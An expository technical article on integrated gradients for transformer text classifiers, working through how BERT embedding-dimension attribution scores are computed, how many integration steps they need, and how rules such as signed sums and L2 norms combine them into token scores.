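# Integrated gradients and the filtering of low-scoring embedding dimensions in transformer text classifiers

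## Token embeddings and attribution scores in a text classifier

Integrated gradients explains a single output of a neural network, such as a 95 per cent probability that a film review is negative, by dividing the credit for it among the numbers that entered the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on images, text and molecules. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, represents each word or piece of a word by a list of several hundred numbers or more, and integrated gradients gives each number its own score. To see which words mattered, a person has to combine each list of scores into one.

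Many scores in such a list are close to zero. In *AD-KD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the scores to train a small language model to imitate a larger one. They discarded the low scores as noise before condensing the rest. Whether the low scores are noise depends on what they measure, which depends on how a classifier gets from words to a prediction.

Wu and colleagues illustrate their point with a fragment of a film review, "seem weird and distanced", which is labeled *negative*. It comes from SST-2, a standard dataset for classifying text as positive or negative. Many SST-2 examples are fragments, such as "deserve a passing grade" and "casual and fun", because its source, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has a sentiment label for every grammatical part of its 11,855 sentences.

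### From words to embeddings

The classifier in the example is BERT-base, the smaller of the two main models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues developed at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). They trained it on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly to predict hidden words from the words around them. Anyone can fine-tune a copy, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, here sentiment.

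BERT's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Wu and colleagues plot the four-word fragment in five panels and name "distance" rather than "distanced" as one of the keywords, so the tokenizer evidently split "distanced" in two. BERT also places a classification token at the start of every input and a separator token at the end, so the fragment enters the model as seven tokens.

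Each token becomes a vector, an ordered list of 768 numbers. To build it, BERT looks up three vectors and adds them number by number: one for the vocabulary entry, one for the token's position in the input, and one for the segment, which distinguishes the first text from the second in tasks that compare two. If a word occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same vocabulary vector but different position vectors, so their sums differ. BERT then applies layer normalisation to the sum, a step that Devlin and colleagues leave implicit but *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* (2020) writes out.

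Layer normalisation brings the numbers in a vector onto a common scale. It subtracts their mean from each number, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the result for a vector z as ((z − μ)/σ) · γ + β, where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and γ and β are the learned scales and shifts.

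Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean from each number and divides by the standard deviation, so changing one number can change all of them. For example, the numbers 1, 1, 5, 5 have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so they become −1, −1, 1, 1 before the learned scale and shift. Raising the third number from 5 to 9 moves the mean to 4 and the standard deviation to about 3.3, which changes all four outputs to −0.90, −0.90, 1.51, 0.30. The 768 numbers of a real token depend on one another in the same way.

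A token's embedding is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a dimension. The numbers are set during training, and nobody assigns a meaning to any dimension, though some may acquire one anyway. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied older sentiment networks with only 60 dimensions and were surprised to find particular dimensions that marked negation.

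### From embeddings to a probability

The seven embeddings pass through 12 transformer layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture drawn from the vectors of all the tokens, with weights that the layer computes for each input. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately, expanding it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and reducing it back to 768. Layer normalisation follows each part. By the last layer, the vector for "weird" also carries information about "seem" and "distance". Any number in any embedding can affect the output through many paths.

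For classification, BERT uses only the final vector of the classification token. A last layer, with 768 weights for each class, turns that vector into one score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. With a logit of 2 for *negative* and −1 for *positive*, the two powers are about 7.39 and 0.37, and the probability of *negative* is 7.39/7.76, or 0.95. The BERT-base classifier of Wu and colleagues classifies 93.7 per cent of the SST-2 development examples correctly.

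### Gradients and attributions

Gradients are one way to find out which inputs matter. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes very slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the gradient of the probability of *negative* is 0.2 for some dimension of "weird", raising that dimension by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.002. If the gradient is −0.2, the same change lowers the probability by about 0.002. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every dimension of every token, whereas erasing the dimensions one at a time would take 5,376 separate runs for the seven-token fragment.

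A word cannot be changed by a small amount. In the vocabulary, "weird" is one of 30,000 entries, and its number only identifies its place in the list. The next entry may be an unrelated word, and no token lies between the two. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a worked example from a software library's documentation, gives this as the reason for computing attributions at the embedding layer, where the input is first represented by values that can change by small amounts.

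Li and colleagues plotted gradients of this kind as heatmaps, with one row for each word and one cell for each of the 60 dimensions. For "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stood out in all three networks they tried. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of the three networks had high gradients only in the second clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. The first clause must therefore have influenced the classification a good deal, which the gradients did not show.

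Softmax alone can produce a mismatch like this. Raising the logit of *negative* by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to its probability when that probability is 0.5, but less than 0.005 when it is already 0.95. A word can therefore be responsible for most of a confident prediction and still have small gradients at the actual input.

An attribution is meant to measure how much an input contributes to the output, which differs from how sensitive the output is to that input. Suppose a linear model computes its output as 3 times one input plus 2 times another. If the inputs are 0.5 and 4, the output is more sensitive to the first, which has the larger coefficient, but the second contributes more (8 compared with 1.5). Sundararajan and colleagues treat gradients as the natural counterpart of these coefficients in a deep network, which makes the gradient times the input's value a reasonable starting point for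 attribution.

The size of the input is measured relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for absent information. Sundararajan and colleagues define attributions relative to a baseline because, they observe, people who blame an event on a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For a network that recognises objects, the baseline can be a black image, and for text they recommend embeddings made entirely of zeros. Wu and colleagues instead fill every position with the embedding of the padding token, which is used to bring short texts up to a standard length.

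Integrated gradients scores each embedding dimension by multiplying the difference between its input and baseline values by the average of its gradients along the straight line from baseline to input. A dimension with the same value in both therefore gets a score of exactly zero. In Seldon's example, the baseline replaces ordinary tokens with padding but keeps the classification and separator tokens, so that those two receive no credit.

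### Condensing the scores

A dimension score is the attribution of one dimension of one token's embedding. A sentence of 20 tokens has 20 × 768, or 15,360, dimension scores. Seldon's example pads three short sentences to 256 tokens each, which produces 589,824. These are too many to read, and most people who consult an explanation want to know about words. Reports therefore usually combine the 768 dimension scores of each token into a single token score, which reduces the 15,360 numbers for the 20-token sentence to 20.

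*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) uses R(x) for the relevance of a token and Rᵢ(x) for the relevance of its i-th dimension. The distinction matters because a token can have several large dimension scores, some positive and some negative, that add up to a token score near zero.

Seldon adds up the scores of a token's embedding dimensions to get one score for the token. In one of its examples, the classifier labels "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you" negative. The token score is positive for "dislike", meaning that the word raised the probability of the predicted label, and negative for "love". *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) also adds up the scores. Its classifier for toxic comments gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" one of 0.085, and integrated gradients attributed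 most of the 0.915 to the word "gay". A developer can recognise and correct such a fault much more easily from one score for "gay" than from a list of 768. Liu and Avci retrained the classifier with a penalty on attributions to such words, after which the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144.

Other ways to combine the scores include averaging their absolute values and taking their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Wu and colleagues use the L2 norm after discarding some of the scores.

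### Top-K dimensions and top-k tokens

"Top-k" refers to different things in two kinds of work with integrated gradients. In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) use the method to steer large language models away from false or toxic answers. They add up all the dimension scores of each token, then select the three tokens with the highest positive totals and the three with the most negative ones. Every dimension of every token therefore contributes to the ranking before any selection takes place.

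Wu and colleagues select scores at an earlier stage, within each token. They keep the K highest of a token's 768 dimension scores and compute the token score from these. They tried values of K between 384 (half the dimensions) and 768 (all of them). Capital K refers to dimensions and lowercase k to tokens.

Selecting the top two tokens in "seem weird and distanced" would perhaps leave "weird" and "distance" and blank out the other five. A top-K filter on dimensions with K = 700 would keep all seven tokens but remove 68 scores from each, 476 of the 5,376 in all. Each token score would then be based on the remaining 700 dimensions. Readers can see token selection in the finished heatmap because words lose their colour, but they cannot spot dimension filtering there unless they already know about it.

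The case for filtering rests on Wu and colleagues' observation that certain dimensions had low attribution scores across both important and unimportant tokens. In their view, such dimensions only blur the contrast between tokens and so "can be regarded as noises". Eight years earlier, Li and colleagues had similarly remarked that using too many dimensions leaves many of them "non-functional" in a task like sentiment analysis. However, they meant dimensions with values close to zero, which is different from having low attribution scores.

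Calling a dimension noise means claiming that the classifier makes little or no real use of it, so that an explanation without it is at least as accurate. A low score is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because small scores can add up. Six hundred dimensions with scores of 0.0005 each would look negligible individually, but together they account for 0.3 in probability.

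## How integrated gradients scores one dimension of one token

An input can change a network's output and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has only one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. As x rises from 0 to 1, f(x) also rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for all larger x. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output changes from 0 to 1, and only x can have caused the change. But f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero, and multiplying it by the displacement (input minus baseline, here 2) gives x a score of zero.

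This flattening is called saturation. Softmax has a similar but more gradual effect on confident predictions. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradients along the path from baseline to input. The gradient is 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as x goes from 1 to 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the displacement of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the entire change in the output.

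### The formula

A text classifier has thousands of input numbers, but the calculation for each of them is the same. Let E stand for the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, and E′ for the baseline embeddings. The number in dimension j of token i is eᵢⱼ in the text and e′ᵢⱼ in the baseline. F is the output to explain, such as the probability of *negative*. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the dimension score is

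IGᵢⱼ = (eᵢⱼ − e′ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(E′ + α(E − E′))/∂eᵢⱼ dα

The part before the multiplication sign is the displacement, and the integral is the average gradient along the straight line. The position on the line is given by α. At α = 0 every token has its baseline embedding, at α = 1 every token has its real one, and at α = 0.5 every number in every embedding is halfway between its baseline and real values.

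All the dimensions of all the tokens move along the line together. When the formula takes the gradient for a dimension of "weird" at α = 0.5, "seem" and "distance" are also halfway along the line. A dimension's score therefore depends on the other tokens in the text, and it can differ from the score that dimension would get if it moved alone.

A positive score means that, as measured by this method, the change from the baseline value to the actual value raised the output. It does not mean that a larger value would raise it further. If a dimension's value is 0.3 below its baseline and its average gradient is −0.1, its score is −0.3 × −0.1 = +0.03, even though increasing the value would on average lower the output.

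### Two tokens with two dimensions each

A made-up classifier is small enough to work through by hand. It reads two tokens with two dimensions each. The first token has the embedding (1, 0.5), the second has (2, 1), and the baseline consists of zeros. The output is

F = e₁₁ · e₂₁ + 2 · e₁₂ − e₂₂

For this input, F is 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 2, and for the baseline it is 0. At any point on the line between them, each number is α times its value in the input.

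The gradient of F with respect to e₁₁, the first dimension of the first token, is e₂₁, because a small increase in e₁₁ raises F by e₂₁ times that increase. Along the line, e₂₁ equals 2α, which grows steadily from 0 to 2, so the gradient averages 1. The displacement of e₁₁ is also 1, so its score is 1 × 1 = 1. The same method gives the other three scores.

| Dimension | Displacement | Gradient on the line | Average gradient | Score |
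|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁₁ | 1 | 2α | 1 | 1 |
| e₁₂ | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| e₂₁ | 2 | α | 0.5 | 1 |
| e₂₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first token's dimension scores are (1, 1) and the second token's are (1, −1). The four scores sum to 2, which is the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

The product e₁₁ · e₂₁ adds 2 to the output, and integrated gradients credits each factor with 1, even though one factor has the value 1 and the other has the value 2. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that in a product of powers, with values measured from the baseline, each input receives credit in proportion to its exponent. For x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, the first input gets 100/101 of the credit and the second gets 1/101. The Shapley value, an alternative method from game theory, would give each input half.

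The example also shows that a dimension's score can differ from the effect of erasing it. Setting e₁₁ to zero removes the whole product and lowers F by 2, twice the score of e₁₁. Setting e₁₂ to zero lowers F by exactly its score. A reader cannot tell from the scores that e₁₁ works only together with e₂₁ while e₁₂ works alone. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

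### Why the scores add up

The match between the scores and the change in output holds for any classifier that meets a mild condition. Let g(α) be the output at position α on the line, so that g(0) = F(E′) and g(1) = F(E). A small step along the line moves every dimension at once, each in proportion to its displacement. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes is the sum of all these effects:

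g′(α) = Σᵢⱼ (eᵢⱼ − e′ᵢⱼ) × ∂F/∂eᵢⱼ

with the gradients taken at position α. Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), or F(E) − F(E′). The right side becomes the sum of all the dimension scores. This is the property called completeness.

In the two-token example, g(α) = 2α² + α − α = 2α². Its rate of change is 4α, and the integral of 4α from 0 to 1 is 2, which equals g(1) − g(0).

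The condition requires F to be continuous and to have gradients almost everywhere. An isolated kink, like the one at x = 1 in the saturation example, is not a problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example where the scores do not exist: max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two inputs, on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two inputs are equal at every point on this line, so the whole line lies on the kink, where the gradient is undefined.

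Completeness means the scores can be read as amounts of probability. If a classifier assigns *negative* a probability of 0.95 for the text and 0.5 for the baseline, the dimension scores add up to 0.45. But completeness constrains only the total. A method that gave all 0.45 to the first dimension of the first token and zero to everything else would also be complete, so the way integrated gradients divides the total needs another justification.

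### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues judged attribution methods by axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. They chose this approach because they could not think of an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or of the altered data. For example, an experimenter could alter the highest-scoring pixels of an image and measure the drop in the output, but the output may drop only because the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on.

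Sensitivity, the axiom that plain gradients violate in the saturation example, has two parts. If the input and baseline differ in only one dimension and produce different outputs, that dimension must get a nonzero score. A dimension that does not affect the output must get a score of zero. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output for every input, even if they are built differently. Integrated gradients meets this requirement because gradients depend only on the function a network computes.

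Linearity requires that if F is a weighted sum of two networks' outputs, such as 0.7 times one plus 0.3 times the other, its scores are the same weighted sum of the two networks' scores. Two dimensions are interchangeable if swapping their values never changes the output. The symmetry axiom requires two such dimensions to get equal scores when they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

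Many methods other than integrated gradients satisfy some of these axioms. For instance, one can collect the gradients along a curved path instead of a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims that turned out to be too strong: that such path methods are the only ones to satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the second part of sensitivity, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

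The problem with the claim about path methods is that it rests on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project among its participants. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share, but a neural network's output can fall as an input rises. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives a counterexample built from a path that doubles back on itself. It satisfies the stated axioms but gives negative scores for a function that only rises, which no path of the intended kind can do. The paper repairs the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls on any path that moves each input steadily towards its final value. The repaired theorem still allows averages over several paths as well as single paths.

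Symmetry does not single out the straight line either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe a counterexample by the mathematicians Lerma and Lucas, in which the path is straight when two dimensions have matching values and bends when they do not. The symmetry axiom applies only to matching values, so it does not rule out this path. A further requirement is that the scores stay the same when an input's unit changes, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients satisfies both this requirement and symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms, but they doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

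A function that returns the smaller of two inputs shows how much the choice of axioms matters. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one at every point on the line after the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

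### What a score leaves open

Under the second part of sensitivity, an irrelevant dimension scores zero, but a relevant dimension can score zero too. For example, take f(x) = x(2 − x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output is 0 at both ends, and x scores 0 because the gradient is positive in the first half of the line and negative in the second, and the two halves cancel. Yet the output is quite sensitive to x at x = 2, since reducing x to 1.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.19.

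*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this kind of case. It proves that, for any method that is both complete and linear, a person who sees only the attributions may do no better than random guessing at telling how the output responds when one input changes near its actual value. The proof assumes that the possible models are about as varied as ordinary neural networks. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took attributions close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, but the theorem shows that such attributions do not justify this conclusion.

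The result means that the axioms alone cannot establish from a low score that the classifier ignores a dimension, so a separate test on that classifier is needed. The result concerns the worst case, and low scores may still be informative for some classifiers. It is also about small changes near the input, whereas a dimension score accounts for the difference from a baseline that may be far away.

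The axioms also don't require the points on the line to make sense as text. A point halfway between the padding embedding and the embedding of "weird" need not lie near the embedding of any word, and BERT was not trained on such inputs. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with two alternative paths whose points lie closer to real words. To compare the methods, they removed the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For BERT on SST-2, the average drop was 0.237 with the straight line and 0.292 with the better of the two alternatives. A larger drop suggests that the removed words had more influence on the prediction, so the gradients at unfamiliar points probably make the straight-line scores somewhat less accurate.

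### Replacing the integral with a sum

For a network like BERT nobody can solve the integral exactly. In practice, a program computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points, takes the average, and multiplies it by the displacement:

IGᵢⱼ ≈ (eᵢⱼ − e′ᵢⱼ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(E′ + (k/m)(E − E′))/∂eᵢⱼ, for k = 1, …, m

The number of points, m, is the step count. With m = 2, the points lie at α = 0.5 and α = 1. In the two-token example, the gradient for e₁₁ is 1 at the first point and 2 at the second. The average is 1.5, and the score is also 1.5 instead of the correct value of 1.

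| Step count m | e₁₁ | e₁₂ | e₂₁ | e₂₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | −1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.05 | −1 | 2.1 |
| Exact integral | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The total is 2 + 2/m, so it takes 20 steps to come within 5 per cent of the correct value. All of the error comes from e₁₁ and e₂₁, whose gradients change along the line. The sum uses the gradient at the far end of each interval, where these two gradients are largest, so it overestimates both scores. The gradients of e₁₂ and e₂₂ are constant, so a single step gives their exact scores.

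*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper limit on the error for sums of this type. The limit is half the sum, over all intervals, of the gradient's rate of change in the interval multiplied by the square of the interval's width. For the gradient of e₁₁, this comes to 1/m, exactly the error in the table. Accuracy thus depends on both the number of points and how abruptly the gradient changes between them.

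### What a single step computes

With m = 1 there is only one point, at k/m = 1, and that point is the input itself. The sum shrinks to one gradient, and the score becomes

(eᵢⱼ − e′ᵢⱼ) × ∂F(E)/∂eᵢⱼ

This is displacement times gradient, the calculation that failed in the saturation example. The baseline still affects the displacement, but the program does not integrate, because it never evaluates the network between the baseline and the input.

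The error can go in either direction. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), one step gives a score of 0 where the integral gives 1. In the two-token example, one step gives a total of 4 where the integral gives 2. One step also gives e₁₁ twice the score of e₁₂, although the integral scores them equally. Anyone who kept only the higher-scoring of the two would discard e₁₂ because of the approximation.

One-step scores still satisfy linearity, implementation invariance, symmetry and the second part of sensitivity, because the gradient at the input has these properties by itself. They lose completeness and the first part of sensitivity, both of which the integral provides.

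One gradient is enough if the gradient stays the same along the entire line. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, mention a class of networks with this property when the baseline is zero. These networks contain no added constants, and multiplying their input by a positive number multiplies their output by the same number. BERT is not in this class because it adds learned constants throughout, and its final softmax cannot scale this way because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

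Wu and colleagues used m = 1 for their main results because more steps would have required far more computation during training. Their plot of "seem weird and distanced", which illustrates the low-scoring dimensions, also uses m = 1, so it shows displacement times gradient at the input. A dimension can look unimportant in this plot because its effect has saturated. With two classes, saturation in the softmax alone shrinks all the gradients at the input by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the dimensions unchanged. Saturation deeper in the network can affect some dimensions more than others.

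They tried step counts from 1 to 8 on two tasks, and the accuracy of the trained student model went up and down without a clear trend. The extra steps brought no reliable gain, which supports their choice in practice. The test gives little evidence about the accuracy of the scores, which they did not measure, and 8 steps is still well below the usual range.

One can also argue for using only the gradient at the input, because the input is the only point on the line certain to be real text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares a gradient-based method for large language models with a version that integrates from a zero baseline. Integration made the attributions worse, apparently because part of the line lies far from anything the models learned to process.

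The evidence for smaller classifiers is mixed. Sanyal and Ren also tested gradient times input, which is the same as integrated gradients with a single step from a zero baseline. On three sentiment datasets, removing the top words chosen by integrated gradients lowered the predicted probability more than twice as much as removing those chosen by gradient times input for the BERT variants DistilBERT and RoBERTa. For BERT, integrated gradients did clearly better on SST-2 (0.237 against 0.168), but the two methods were nearly equal on the other two datasets. In a second test, which kept only the top words, gradient times input was slightly better for BERT on all three. A one-step score may therefore rank words in BERT about as well as an integrated one, but it is a different quantity, and its scores are not guaranteed to add up.

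### How many steps are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the correct value. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network. To check each result against completeness, they advise developers to add up all the scores, compare the total with F(E) − F(E′), and increase the step count if the two do not roughly agree. The check needs only two extra evaluations of the network.

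Later work has mostly used one step count for a whole model or dataset. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, tested whether this is safe for BERT and RoBERTa. They took 100 texts from each of three classification datasets, including SST-2, and for each text recorded the smallest step count that brought the total within 5 per cent of the correct value.

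This number varied widely from text to text. For BERT-large on a dataset of news articles, about 60 of the 100 texts needed at most 100 steps, and 98 needed at most 1,000. A few did not settle even with 5,000 steps, when errors could still exceed 700 per cent. For BERT-base, which Wu and colleagues used as a teacher, the error fell below 5 per cent for every text within 1,000 steps. But the error could rise again as the number of steps grew, so a text whose error falls below 5 per cent has not necessarily converged.

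Makino and colleagues trace the problem to spikes in the gradient, which is close to zero along most of the line but changes sharply within a short stretch. The position of that stretch differs from text to text. Suppose the gradient is 50 between α = 0.14 and α = 0.16 and zero elsewhere, which makes the true average 1. Ten steps, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, miss the spike and give an average of 0. Twenty steps hit it once, at 0.15, and give 50/20, or 2.5. Doubling the number of steps therefore increases the error from 100 to 150 per cent. They propose setting the step count for each text separately, for example by doubling it until the error stabilises.

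Choosing the points by a more sophisticated method does not always make the scores more accurate. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, chooses the positions and weights of m points so that the result is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. With one point, at α = 0.5, it would give all four scores in the two-token example correctly. Feng and colleagues use this property by building networks entirely from polynomials, so that they can calculate the required number of points in advance. BERT is not a polynomial, and Makino and colleagues found that evenly spaced points were consistently more accurate in their tests.

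Step counts in other recent work vary by a factor of more than 100. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of an Earth-system model, reports that 4 steps account for 99.42 per cent of a change in predicted temperature. *LIG* (2026) typically uses 32 steps to study the layers of BERT-base. For language models with seven or eight billion parameters, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 500 steps for three models and 1,000 for a fourth, Qwen, whose totals converged more slowly. The number of steps can determine whether a finding appears. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a difference in how similar certain attributions were was indistinguishable from zero with one step, at 0.06, but was between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven steps.

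Individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct, because their errors can cancel. For the same two tokens as before, if the output is e₁₁ · e₂₁ − 4 · e₁₂ · e₂₂, the exact scores are 1 and −1 for each token, and they add up to 0, the correct change in output. A single step gives 2 and −2 for each token, so every score is twice what it should be, but the total is still 0.

The order of the scores can be just as misleading, because it can stay stable even when the values are badly wrong. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributed a language model's uncertainty about an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the tokens of the question, using a variant of integrated gradients that picks points on the line at random. With a zero baseline, increasing the number of points barely changed the ranking of the tokens (the median correlation was 0.98), but the sum of the scores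 differed from the correct total by a median of 0.64. The test covered only four artificial cases.

A more direct check is to compute the scores with m steps and again with 2m, then compare them one by one. *GNN-VIEW* reports the correlation between two such sets alongside the gap in the total. A correlation would miss the error in the last two-token example, because all the scores there are wrong by the same factor. Comparing the values would reveal it, since going from one step to two changes the size of each score from 2 to 1.5 while the total stays at 0.

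## From dimension scores to a token score

Integrated gradients scores each embedding dimension separately, so each token in BERT-base has 768 scores. Finding which token mattered most requires combining them into one score per token. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can produce different token rankings from the same dimension scores, even if those scores are exact.

Most published work uses one of four rules. In the table, a₁, a₂ and so on are the dimension scores of one token. The table shows the result of each rule for the two tokens of the made-up classifier, whose dimension scores were (1, 1) and (1, −1).

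| Rule | Calculation | Token with (1, 1) | Token with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | a₁ + a₂ + … | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | signed sum divided by the number of dimensions | 1 | 0 |
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute values | 2 | 2 |
| L2 norm | √(a₁² + a₂² + …) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The mean divides each token's signed sum by the number of dimensions, which is the same for every token. This makes the scores smaller but doesn't change their ranking, so any finding about rankings by the mean also applies to rankings by the signed sum.

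The signed sum assigns all of the attribution to the first token. Both norms give the two tokens equal scores, and would do so even if the second token's dimension scores were (−1, −1), meaning that it lowered the output by 2.

### What the signed sum measures

Adding up a token's dimension scores gives the integrated-gradients score of the token as a whole. Imagine that each token has a dial, t, which moves all its numbers together from the baseline embedding at t = 0 to the real embedding at t = 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to the dial is

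∂F/∂t = Σⱼ (eⱼ − e′ⱼ) × ∂F/∂eⱼ

Each token can be treated as a single input by giving it a scaling factor that moves its whole embedding from the baseline at 0 to its actual value at 1. The gradient of the model's output with respect to that factor, averaged as all the tokens' factors increase together from 0 to 1, equals the sum of the token's dimension scores. Treating tokens as the inputs therefore gives the signed sum without having to choose a rule for combining dimensions. This is a natural way to treat text, because a writer can remove "weird" from a review but can't remove one of the 768 numbers in its embedding.

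In terms of the dials t₁ and t₂, the made-up classifier is F = 2t₁t₂ + t₁ − t₂. The gradient for t₁ is 2t₂ + 1, which averages 2 along the line, and the gradient for t₂ is 2t₁ − 1, which averages 0. These averages are the two signed sums in the table.

The signed sum preserves completeness, so a score of 0.2 for "weird" means that the word contributes 0.2 to the total change in probability. It also preserves direction, so "dislike" and "love" get scores with opposite signs in Seldon's example. A norm would give both words positive scores.

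The drawback is that positive and negative dimension scores can cancel. The second token of the made-up classifier scores 0 because it raises the output through one dimension and lowers it through the other, and these effects balance along the line from the baseline to the input. Yet erasing the token (setting t₂ to 0) lowers the output from 2 to 1. In a heatmap, it would look like a word that the classifier ignored.

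The L2 norm also does poorly on this example because it gives both tokens the same score, although erasing the first lowers the output by 3, three times the effect of erasing the second. The signed sum ranks the tokens correctly but wrongly implies that the second has no effect.

With 768 dimensions, scores can cancel far more. Suppose that every dimension score of a token is either 0.01 or −0.01. The L2 norm is then about 0.28, whatever the signs. If all the signs agree, the signed sum is 7.68 or −7.68. If the signs are random, the signed sum is typically only about 0.28 in size, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. This matches the L2 norm because squaring the sum gives the squares of the individual scores plus products of different scores, and with random signs those products average out to zero.

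### What a norm measures

A norm measures the size of the dimension scores regardless of sign, so positive and negative scores can't cancel and give a token a score of zero. However, the token scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output. In the made-up example, the two L2 norms total 2.83, while the output changed by 2.

The L2 norm favours a few large scores over many small ones, compared with the L1 norm, because it squares each score before summing. A token with 768 scores of 0.001 has an L1 norm of 0.768 and an L2 norm of 0.028. A token with one score of 0.1 and zeros elsewhere has an L1 and L2 norm of 0.1. The L2 norm therefore ranks the second token higher, although its signed sum is less than a seventh of the first token's.

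The L1 norm has a practical advantage when a word or passage consists of several tokens. If "distanced" is two tokens, the L1 norm of all 1,536 scores is the sum of the two tokens' L1 norms. L2 norms don't add up this way. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes a comparison method that scores a source passage by adding up the L1 norms of its tokens' gradients.

Norms are also nonlinear, so the order of operations matters. Suppose someone wants to know why a model preferred one answer to another. Subtracting one answer's dimension scores from the other's and then taking the norm gives a different result from subtracting the two norms, whereas signed sums give the same result in either order. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) takes the gradient of the difference between the two probabilities, then applies the L1 or L2 norm.

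The best theoretical argument for the L2 norm concerns plain gradients. *Jacobian Scopes* proves that the L2 norm of a token's gradient is the largest change in the output, per unit of distance, that a small shift of the token's embedding can cause. If the gradient is (3, 4), its norm is 5, so a shift of length 0.01 can raise the output by at most about 0.05, which happens when the shift is in the direction of the gradient. This interpretation of the norm holds whatever the signs of the gradient's components.

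The argument does not apply to integrated gradients, whose dimension scores are products of a displacement and an average gradient. The L2 norm of these products depends on which axes describe the embedding. In the made-up classifier, the second token's displacement (2, 1) and average gradient (0.5, −1) are at right angles. If the axes are rotated so that one points along (2, 1), the displacement becomes (2.24, 0) and the average gradient becomes (0, −1.12), so the token's scores change from (1, −1) to (0, 0). The first token's scores change from (1, 1) to (2, 0).

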